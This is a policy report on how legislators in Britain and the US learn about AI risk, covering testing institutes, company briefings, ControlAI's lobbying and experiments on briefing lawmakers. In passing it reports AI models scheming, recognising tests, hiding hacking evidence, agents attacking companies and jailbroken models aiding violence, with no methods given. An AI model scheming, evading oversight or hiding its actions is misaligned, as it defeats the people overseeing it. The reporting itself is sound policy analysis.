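Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can examine AI models before release if the developer agrees. Both test whether models can do dangerous things, such as helping with cyberattacks, and work on better tests. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

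Governments struggle to hire these testers because AI companies offer high salaries and company shares. Britain exempted its institute from the usual limits on civil service pay, which narrows the pay gap but can't close it. The department also lets people from industry spend a year in the public sector. They bring current knowledge, but those who expect to return to a company may be reluctant to upset it.

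Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. In August 2026 the US government introduced a pre-release security review for advanced models, but that is voluntary too. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported in September that the review's terms were still unclear and that industry observers doubted its force.

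CAISI's position is also insecure. The Trump administration changed its name and mission in 2025 without a new law, and a later administration could do the same. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill from June 2026, includes a section on the center near the beginning (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). A law that set out CAISI's duties would make it harder for a president to shrink or redirect it.

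Outsiders can't easily tell how much these institutes improve AI models, because a company that fixes a flaw before release has little reason to advertise it. The institutes also work for ministers and agency heads, not legislators. Transformer calls the British institute "world-leading", but most of the British parliamentarians García Martínez met had barely used AI. The institute's staff could help them more by regularly briefing parliamentary committees on its test results, including those it can't publish.

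### Relying on companies for information

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, the briefings covered the companies' new models' cyber abilities and what these meant for critical infrastructure. Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages. The staff therefore had few other ways to learn what the models could do. OpenAI said it had held several briefings for House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly.

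The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings help ensure that Congress asks the right questions. The drawback is that the companies decide what to present. A developer can describe its model's dangers accurately and leave out how often its own safeguards failed. The briefings also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Such copying may well be a security threat, but it is also a commercial threat to both companies, and staff without technical training would find it hard to separate the two. Because the briefings were classified, the staff couldn't simply ask a university researcher what was missing.

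At a briefing, members of the committee also saw how jailbroken models (models with their safeguards bypassed) could help a person carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, called it "very scary" and wanted guardrails. But to judge how much a jailbroken model adds to the danger, members would also need to know what the same person could have found with a search engine. A technically trained adviser would probably have raised this.

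British MPs face similar pressure. Several of them, and their staff, told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits. Lawmakers may also want AI companies to build in their districts, which would give them a reason to go easy on those companies. At a private House meeting with AI executives and academics, Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms, according to an account published by the Office of Rep. Min.

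Congress could ask companies for information they would rather not volunteer. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers and be able to issue subpoenas. Reports within 48 hours would give lawmakers facts much sooner, though a company would still be the first to decide what counts as an incident and how to describe it.

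Outside auditors could check those descriptions, but Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is becoming harder to understand why models behave as they do. Committee staff would also need to know enough to notice when an auditor had tested the wrong thing.

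### A joint committee on AI

No congressional committee has sole responsibility for technology, so several work on AI. The Brennan Center argues that committees with expert staff build up knowledge over time, but that this is difficult when each covers only part of a subject. In September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

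Two months later the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, went further. Its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee with members from both chambers, which Congress would set up for a particular purpose and usually for a limited time. The committee would address automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors. The think tank considers this threat serious and urgent enough that Congress should act decisively.

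A joint committee would help with some parts of this problem more than others. IFP, another think tank, identifies three claims in the July 2026 letter from AI company employees: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow it down is a good response. A committee could investigate the first claim by demanding the companies' internal records. The second depends on predictions about systems that don't exist yet, so hearings could clarify the disagreement but probably not end it. The third depends partly on a political choice about how much progress to give up for safety.

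Congress has already tried weaker versions of this idea. A bipartisan Senate working group recommended in a 2024 report that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years. The House set up a 24-member task force that could recommend policies but not write bills. *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the task force's final report non-committal and high-level. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* similarly reports that working groups and new committees failed to get bills beyond basic proposals and road maps.

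Speaker Mike Johnson then refused to reconvene the task force, so House Democrats created their own panel in December 2025. Critics immediately objected to its members' ties to industry. MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts* notes that one member, Josh Gottheimer, is a former Microsoft executive who owns millions of dollars of the company's stock, which he says an independent manager controls.

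A joint committee would therefore need real powers. Congress gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, the authority to write bills. Its members and staff became experts, but expertise can also bring a committee closer to the industry it oversees. Critics came to see this one as too friendly to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. In 2011 Congress set up a joint select committee to cut the deficit and promised its bill a vote in both chambers without amendments. The twelve members, six from each party, could not agree on a bill, so the special voting rules did not help.

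The existing committees are the more immediate obstacle. When Obernolte pushed for a House select committee, he told Axios (2025) that other committees feared losing jurisdiction. He suggested the new committee could launch bills and then let the others review them. This would protect their role, but each review could also delay or weaken a bill.

The same dispute returned after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee and Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint one. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others made no sense. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,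 add that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, had not said whether he supported a select committee.

Calling a joint committee the best chance for action seems too optimistic. Such a committee would be worth having if it could issue subpoenas, hire technical staff and propose bills, but Congress could get some of the same benefit sooner by adding specialists to existing committees. A temporary committee would also lose its staff when it closed, unless a revived Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) or a permanent committee took them on.

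House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with no power over bills. It plans to assess incidents quickly through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. These assessments could begin right away, but much of the information would again come from the companies.

### Is lack of knowledge the main obstacle?

Better-informed governments do not necessarily pass more laws. Britain has a strong testing institute and a parliamentary science office but no AI bill. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 while it was still setting up the office that would enforce the rules for the most capable models.

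American states also legislate without much expertise. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) reports that many state legislators feel unequipped to deal with AI. Transformer counts 1,346 AI bills introduced across 48 states in 2026, which shows that legislators who feel unprepared are still willing to try. Introducing a bill is easy and most bills fail, so the count is weak evidence of the quality of the resulting laws.

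Knowledge doesn't remove political disagreement either. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have worked on AI legislation in more detail than almost anyone else in Congress. They wrote the FRONTIER Act together, but by the end of November Trahan was rewriting it and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override state AI laws only where they are weaker and would require audits when AI systems help to build new models. Technical knowledge would not settle how much power states should have. Any such bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and President Trump could veto it.

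Some politicians treat government's lack of technical knowledge as a reason not to regulate. In September Johnson said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, and that any regulation should be a partnership with industry, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Developers do know more, but few members of Congress could design an aircraft or a medicine, and they regulate both by setting goals in law and leaving the details to agencies that employ specialists. Johnson's point therefore supports strengthening CAISI at least as much as it supports relying on the companies.

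Lack of technical knowledge probably limits the quality of AI laws more than their number. Legislators without independent advice may copy a company's definitions into a bill, or choose a computing threshold that better training methods soon make useless. The risk is greatest after a serious incident, when legislators may want a bill within weeks and have no time to hire people who could help write a good one.

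## Face-to-face briefings of lawmakers

Legislators without a technical adviser learn about AI from visitors. In a briefing, outsiders explain an issue to a legislator or staffer, and often finish with a request. Technology companies hold these meetings frequently. Since 2023, a few small non-profits have held hundreds of their own to explain how people might lose control of AI and what a legislature could do about it.

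### From the first email to the request

The most detailed account comes from García Martínez, who briefed British parliamentarians for ControlAI. Approaching those already interested in AI was slow, so she also wrote to people she had no connection to, and more of them agreed to a 45-minute meeting than she expected. She never took silence as a refusal and sent reminders, because parliamentarians receive so many messages that a reply depends largely on which one is at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry at the reminders, and some people thanked her for them. At the end of a meeting, she asked which colleagues might be interested and requested an introduction if they were hard to reach.

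García Martínez opens by quoting the 2023 extinction statement rather than claiming herself that AI could cause human extinction. If she made the claim herself, a listener would ask how, and she would have to persuade a stranger of something alarming without any scientific standing of her own. She hands over the list of signatories, briefly explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians are surprised that people building the technology signed. She tells them that she was too, and that it made her ask what was behind the concern. By then, listeners usually want to know what is behind it too.

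Showing an MP a list of signatories probably works better than making a bare claim, but the list leaves out everyone who declined to sign. The MP could leave the meeting without learning that Yann LeCun, a scientist of similar standing, thinks the signatories are wrong. The signatories also agreed only that the risk deserves priority, not on how large it is.

The explanation starts from what the listener already knows. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI model learns from data, and looking inside it reveals little about how it works. García Martínez sums this up as "AI is grown, not built." She wants phrases that parliamentarians can remember, because constituents and colleagues will ask them why they support the campaign. For the same reason, she avoids jargon such as "AGI" and "frontier systems". As evidence on loss of control, she describes experiments by Apollo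 Research, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that leading models could scheme to reach a goal. She sometimes explains first that a system can scheme without being conscious or evil.

Politicians also need to know whether voters care about AI risk. ControlAI's polling with YouGov found that 79 percent of people in Britain supported an AI regulator and 87 percent wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. These results suggest that a politician who backs regulation will upset few people, but they don't show that voters would reward her, since people can agree with a proposal and still choose their MP on taxes or hospitals. García Martínez also brings recent newspaper articles, which parliamentarians usually ask to keep.

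She argues for regulation mainly by comparing AI with bridges and drugs. Before a bridge opens, engineers have to show that it can carry several times the heaviest expected load. A company with a new drug has to test it in several phases and convince a regulator that it is safe and effective. If AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should meet similar standards. Someone who disagrees has to argue either that the rules for bridges and drugs are too strict or that AI is different.

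Engineers know how to calculate what a bridge can carry, but nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a very capable AI system will stay under human control. A developer that had to prove its systems would stay under control might be unable to release the most advanced ones. Supporters would say that is the right result, but an MP who accepts the comparison with bridges may not realise that she is agreeing to something close to a ban on those systems.

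Some parliamentarians suspect that the heads of AI companies are exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This answers the charge of hype well, but it shows only that these people believe their warnings.

One parliamentarian told a briefer's team that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. The briefer recommends asking in response whether boards always prevent harm, since most people will admit that they don't. A more specific answer is that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within five days. The board hadn't accused him of building a dangerous model, but the episode showed how hard it can be for directors to overrule staff and investors.

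Other listeners doubt that AI is powerful enough to worry about. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" García Martínez finds that real examples of worrying behaviour help to address this doubt, and the break-ins of summer 2026 are better examples than those she had at the time. A few listeners are defeatist and ask how a government that can't keep videos of suicides off the internet could manage something this powerful. She answers that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so it's important to act before then.

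The meeting ends with a request to support a public statement. García Martínez puts little weight on compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. She gives more weight to a signature, an introduction or an offer to sponsor an event in Parliament.

### ControlAI's results

About one in three of the lawmakers in these meetings later supported the campaign, although people had told ControlAI that politicians would never sign anything so strongly worded. Andrea (2026), who works at ControlAI, reports a rate of about one in two up to January 2026. More recent figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. Both writers acknowledge the conflict of interest.

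| Up to | Briefings | British supporters | Share of British lawmakers who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 lawmakers, all British | About a third of those briefed | One in three |
| January 2026 | Over 200 lawmakers in several countries | Over 110 | About one in two |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in several countries | Not given | Not given |
| May 2026 | Over 160 meetings in Britain | 125 | 48.5 percent |

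The rate may have risen because ControlAI improved its pitch, because AI was in the news more, or because some people signed months after their briefing. Not every signature came from a briefing. If each of 160 meetings had been with one lawmaker who hadn't yet signed, a rate of 48.5 percent would give about 78 supporters, leaving 47 who joined in some other way. Recruitment has also slowed, from about eight British supporters a month up to January 2026 to at most about five a month from then until May. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125".

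Supporters sign a milder text than ControlAI's own aims might suggest. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, they agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not for a ban. Supporters can also want more British AI. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

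In the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, roughly one office in six. It did this in about nine months with little more than one full-time employee. It now reports over 100 briefings of members and staff since mid-2025. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament has held several hearings on superintelligence.

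Constituents' emails seem much less efficient than meetings. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these directly produced 5 to 10 supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 supporters is a lot. The table shows three of the closest, with rates calculated from lgonza's figures.

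| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | Staff working on Parliament | Supporters per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |

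ControlAI recruited lawmakers quickly for a group that started without contacts in Parliament. But lgonza's claim that ControlAI achieved more per staff member than Zero Hour depends on how many people Zero Hour employed. If it employed only one, Zero Hour did better. The Big Ask looks the least efficient of the three campaigns, but it led to the Climate Change Act of 2008.

### Would they have signed anyway?

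None of these figures shows how many lawmakers changed their minds because of a briefing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ControlAI wrote to 200 lawmakers, 80 agreed to meet, and 40 of those signed. It could report a 50% success rate, but only 20% of the lawmakers it approached would have signed, and the 80 who agreed to meet were probably more sympathetic to begin with. If 15 of the 40 would have signed after reading an email, the meetings produced only 25 signatures. In reality, some lawmakers did sign by email without a meeting.

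lgonza accepts that some supporters might have reached similar views without ControlAI, but argues that it was clearly the main cause, because so many legislators have publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction only in Britain. Before the campaign, lgonza could find just one legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, the US congressman Ted Lieu. This is decent evidence that ControlAI produced the signatures. It is weaker evidence that the briefings persuaded anyone, since legislators seldom sign a statement that nobody has offered them. Many may have been willing to sign all along.

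To learn whether its briefings persuade lawmakers or just attract those who already agree, ControlAI could choose at random which lawmakers to approach first, then compare them with the others before approaching the others too. It could count speeches and parliamentary questions as well as signatures, because a lawmaker can sign a statement and then give it no further thought.

### Briefing congressional staffers

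In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil held between 50 and 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers. He found them curious and without settled opinions on AI policy. Many asked whether he had draft legislation, a short text written like a bill. He brought nothing in writing until halfway through the meetings, when he began bringing a printed page that explained CAIS and summarised some regulatory ideas. He thought his main effect was to get staffers to think more about AI and rank it higher among perhaps a hundred priorities.

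Advocates have since begun to bring lawmakers draft legislation. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill against superintelligence that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in the British Parliament, although bills from individual members rarely become law there.

The Center for AI Policy tried to turn briefings into lasting relationships. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Jason Green-Lowe, its director, reports that it held 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff. It met most of the congressional staffers responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter. Its panels on subjects such as AI and music or education attracted staffers who had never heard of the group. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Congress to demonstrate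 AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the exhibits.

The group published a complete model bill in 2024. A year later it rewrote the bill to appeal more to Republicans, giving private auditors a larger role and reducing bureaucracy. Green-Lowe says that three congressional offices accepted changes the group suggested to their own bills, including one to make safety officials financially independent. None of those bills passed, though that Congress passed very little legislation. He won't name the offices because that would break Washington conventions, so outsiders can't check how much the changes mattered.

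In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the group's usual donors would no longer fund it and that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. It shut down later that year. He thinks donors who worry about AI spend too much on research and too little on advocacy. The group's donors may instead have doubted that the meetings were achieving much, and without a comparison group he had no strong evidence to change their minds. Staffers who had come to rely on the group's advice lost it a year before the summer of 2026, when they would have needed it most.

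### Whether the accessible offices have any power

One critic of Wasil's approach, who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington, argued that a fifth of the members of Congress hold over 80 percent of the power. In his view, the least powerful half are the easiest to meet, and many of their staffers are good at making visitors feel heard. The important work happens in committees, where the chair largely decides which bills get attention. His percentages are a guess, but his general point is plausible. Offices with little influence have more time for visitors, so advocates who judge their success by the number of meetings will tend to visit those offices.

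Wasil agreed that committees matter a great deal, especially to someone who wants a particular bill to pass. He added that many bills die because nobody makes them a priority, so a bill also needs at least one committee member, not necessarily the chair, to champion it.

Green-Lowe accepts his critic's point that almost any group can get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because Congress finds it easier to humour visitors than to refuse them. But he says his team regularly met legislative directors (who oversee an office's work on bills) and committee lawyers, and that these people contacted the team for advice. If so, the group had more access than the critic describes.

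After Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, some offices that had little power when Wasil or ControlAI visited will run committees. The earlier briefings will help more if the staffers who attended still work in those offices.

The criticism applies to Britain too, since ControlAI has mostly met members of both Houses of Parliament who hold no government post. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office, and its supporters include a former minister for AI. Members without a government post can raise a subject, though they can't make the government agree with them. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, and in March Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down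 data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

### Russell and Kokotajlo before the Senate

Testimony is more formal than a briefing. The witness speaks on the record to a whole committee, usually after submitting a longer written statement, and then answers questions. A researcher who testifies may reach the committee's senior members, who are hard to meet privately.

When Russell testified in 2023, few senators had much experience with language models, so his written testimony builds up slowly. He begins by defining a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. He then describes a language model as a program that estimates which words tend to follow others. "Happy birthday", for instance, is far more common than "happy under". A model that uses only the three preceding words writes grammatical but meaningless text, while ChatGPT, which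 at that time used about 3,000, could write coherent text.

This leads Russell to the control problem. People write to achieve things, such as selling a product or winning an election, so a model that learns to imitate their writing may pick up goals of its own. Nobody understands how these models work inside, so nobody can find out what those goals are. His example is a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, however often Roose changed the subject. Russell also warns against being too impressed by AI, because his group had shown that an average human player could beat Go programs far stronger than the world's best players by playing in an unusual way.

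Three years later, the Senate had actual incidents to discuss. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reprints the five-minute statement Daniel Kokotajlo gave on 30 September. He had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at Russell's hearing, chaired this one.

Kokotajlo explained that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. He spent almost no time on how AI models work. He said that people are now like managers of AI employees, but after that point would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on explanations written by AIs. About a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he expected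 automated research to involve groups hundreds of times larger.

Kokotajlo also argued that problems will become harder to notice. AI models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow a model's reasoning by reading the text it writes while working on a problem, but he thinks this is becoming less reliable. Models that are very good at hacking may also hide evidence of what they have done.

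Kokotajlo made two requests. The first was for much more openness from AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and had only six days on site. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. The second was to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10 percent as an example of a lower level.

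The second request depends on the first. A company could call an experiment "product testing" instead of research, and a regulator without access to its records would have no way to object. A limit on all AI research would also cover safety research, which Kokotajlo wants more of, unless the rules made an exception. According to a viewer's comment on Kokotajlo's post, Hawley favoured making developers clearly liable for harm, and Kokotajlo considered this necessary but not enough, because the first company to build such a system would make a great deal of money and penalties would come very late.

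### What House members wanted to know

Members' own questions are often about something else. In April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee invited company executives and academics to a roundtable on AI and American power. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reprints a news report of the discussion:

- James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia, worried that federal employees were putting sensitive data into chatbots.
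- William Timmons, a Republican from South Carolina, asked whether it should be illegal to use AI to make pornographic images of real people.
- John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, feared that an AI model might stop US forces from using lethal force because it considered this immoral.
- Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and its demand for energy.
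- Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the AI race might mean that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected national security. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that their constituents expected lawmakers, rather than companies, to protect them.

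Most of these questions are not about losing control of AI, but an adviser could have connected some of them to it, and an advocate who starts from a member's own concern has less to explain. McGuire, for example, was describing a system that refuses its operators' orders. He disliked the reason for the refusal, but the engineering problem is the same whether a model overrides a commander on moral grounds or ignores its developer for worse reasons.

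Members can also change their priorities quickly. In September 2026 Ansari helped introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and in November she called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI development at the top of their agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). AI agents had broken into outside companies in the meantime, so the roundtable may have had little to do with the change.

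### Blunt and modest messages

Advocates disagree about what to tell lawmakers and what to request. These are separate choices, and people combine them in different ways.

| Advocate | Danger emphasised | Request |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI in the United States | Extinction | A global ban on superintelligence |
| ControlAI's British statement | Extinction and threats to security | Binding regulation of the most powerful systems |
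| Center for AI Policy | Biological weapons, rapid self-improvement by AI and gradual loss of human power | Mandatory audits, with government power to block a release |
| Russell, 2023 | Present harms and loss of control, up to extinction | Basic safety requirements |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI systems that build their successors and hide their faults | Openness and less computing power for AI research |

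ControlAI argues for bluntness partly on grounds of honesty. García Martínez writes that an advocate who believes AI could cause extinction helps nobody by hiding that belief. Andrea adds the strategic argument that preventing superintelligence would require countries to spend money and diplomatic influence for years, which they will do only if they take the danger as seriously as nuclear war. A politician who has heard only about faulty chatbots has no reason to make that effort.

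In the United States, ControlAI declines to support policies that don't address the risk of extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. It argues that the danger remains if anyone, in any country, builds superintelligence. On that view, a law on audits could even do harm by letting Congress believe it had solved the problem.

Green-Lowe favors a more modest request because he thinks Congress could pass it. Congressional offices prefer bills with a good chance of passing, and they often asked his team what other groups thought of a proposal. He admits that audits can't guarantee safety or permanently stop anyone from releasing a superintelligent system, but he expects them to catch many of the flaws most likely to cause an accidental catastrophe in the next few years. Audits would also bring technical staff into government, and his model bill would help officials track AI chips, so the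 government could impose a pause if it later wanted one.

Modest requests also win support from people who reject the fear. Atkinson doubts that AI will kill people on such a scale, but he still wants more safety research. It would be hard to persuade someone like him to support a ban on superintelligence, and opponents of the American bill warn that slowing development would make the country less competitive.

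In 2023, Wasil listed loss of control among other dangers without stressing it. He now thinks that advocates should do more to explain how AI might improve suddenly or automate its own research, and that lawmakers have become more willing to listen.

The British results suggest that strong language about danger puts off fewer lawmakers than many advocates feared. They are weaker evidence about strong requests, because the statement's supporters asked only for regulation. A better test came in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In May, 93 members of the two Houses had supported ControlAI's milder statement. The two groups may not be the same people, and the summer's break-ins had made a ban easier to defend, but the drop in support is small given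 how much more the lawmakers were asking for.

The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A minister who refuses a ban might still accept audits, so a campaign that supports only a ban could end up with neither. An advocate can avoid this by asking for audits while saying openly that she thinks they are not enough.

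## Experiments on what legislators do with information

Advocates disagree about how bluntly to talk to lawmakers, and experiments could test some of their claims. ControlAI's signature counts can't show how many lawmakers would have signed without a briefing. Political scientists who study legislatures face the same problem. Party leaders and committees choose whom to inform, and legislators seek out colleagues they already agree with, so members who know more about a bill differ in many other ways from those who know less.

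Random assignment avoids this problem. A researcher has a computer choose at random which legislators get a briefing. Since nobody's sympathies affect the choice, the two groups should be alike in party, interests and everything else, except for chance differences. She can calculate how large those are likely to be. If the group chosen for briefings later supports a bill more often than chance would explain, the briefings caused the difference. She has to count everyone the computer chose, including those who refused to meet, or the two groups would no longer be alike.

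### Emails about AI to 7,300 offices

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar that December. They randomly varied the email's content (a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank) and its emphasis (technological competition or ethics), which made six versions. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about competition between the United States and China.

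The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the background email, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. Emails about competition did as well as emails about ethics, whatever the legislator's party.

These gains are relative, so their absolute size depends on how many offices responded to the background email, a number that is not in the abstract. If each kind of content went to a third of the offices, or about 2,430, the gains at three possible response rates would be as follows.

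| Response to background email | Offices engaged: background | Offices engaged: expert information | Offices engaged: story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 62 | 65 |
| 5% | 122 | 156 | 163 |
| 10% | 243 | 311 | 326 |

If the rate were 2 percent, gains of this size could easily be due to chance, so the true rate was probably higher. Even if it were 10 percent, a story would have interested only 83 more offices than the background email did. The difference between stories and expert information would be 15 offices, which is too small to show which works better.

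A click shows that an office was interested, not that it was persuaded, though Schiff and Schiff describe stories as at least as persuasive as expert information. A staffer may open a fact sheet, disagree with it and never mention it to the legislator. Advocates can therefore use the experiment to learn how to get an office's attention, but not to predict how the legislator will vote.

The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released. According to *How new issues become polarized* (2026), states considered just over 150 bills on AI and algorithmic tools between 2019 and 2022, far fewer than legislators introduced in 2026 alone. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage with the emails, and few such states can be left. Legislators also responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

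In a Danish experiment that also used clicks, Senninger and Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 political candidates to compare their interest in four kinds of information: public concern about a problem, attention from rival parties, news stories and statistics (*Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, 2024). Statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, according to Poliscidata's *Why Politicians Click*. This gives some support to ControlAI's habit of bringing polls to its meetings.

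### Briefings on veterans' bills

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) measured an outcome closer to a decision, namely whether legislators cosponsored a colleague's bill by publicly adding their names to it. While working as an intern for the bipartisan Veterans Caucus in an unnamed Southern state legislature, he prepared one-page reports on 16 bills to help veterans. Each explained the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost.

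For each of 76 members of the lower house, he randomly chose four of the 16 bills and planned to explain them in a private meeting. This assigned 304 pairs of a legislator and a bill to a briefing and left 912 pairs for comparison. All 76 members agreed to meet, and he briefed 74 of them in person. He told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others. The difference is 5.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.1 to 9.6). That is a relative increase of more than 60 percent, but it amounts to about 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for every five meetings.

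The briefings probably did more than remind members that the bills existed. Every member hears about a bill that reaches a vote, yet the effect was about the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for the others (5.2 points).

Information could also reduce support. One bill contained a serious drafting error that its sponsor later corrected. About 93 percent of the members Zelizer had not briefed on the bill voted for the corrected version, compared with 76 percent of those he had briefed. He warns against relying on this result because it comes from a single bill that he picked out afterwards. The briefings produced no other results on votes, since nobody voted against any of the other bills.

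Briefings mainly influenced members who already tended to agree with a bill's sponsor, which Zelizer measured by how many of the sponsor's other bills each member had cosponsored. For members with an average level of agreement, a briefing raised the chance of cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 percent, but for those with a low level it made little difference. If briefings on AI work the same way, they will win support mainly from legislators who are already sympathetic.

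In a separate experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. This time, support for the bills rose most among members outside the sponsor's party. Zelizer isn't sure why, but he suggests that members are usually more wary of the other party's bills than the content justifies, and that discussion removes much of this extra suspicion. An advocate who needs votes from both parties might therefore do better to arrange a discussion between members than to brief them one at a time.

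### How positions spread between colleagues

Legislators often take a cue from a colleague instead of studying a bill themselves. Zelizer measured this in a legislature where most members shared an office suite, usually with a friend from a similar district. After briefing one member on a randomly chosen bill, he checked whether her officemate became more likely to support it too.

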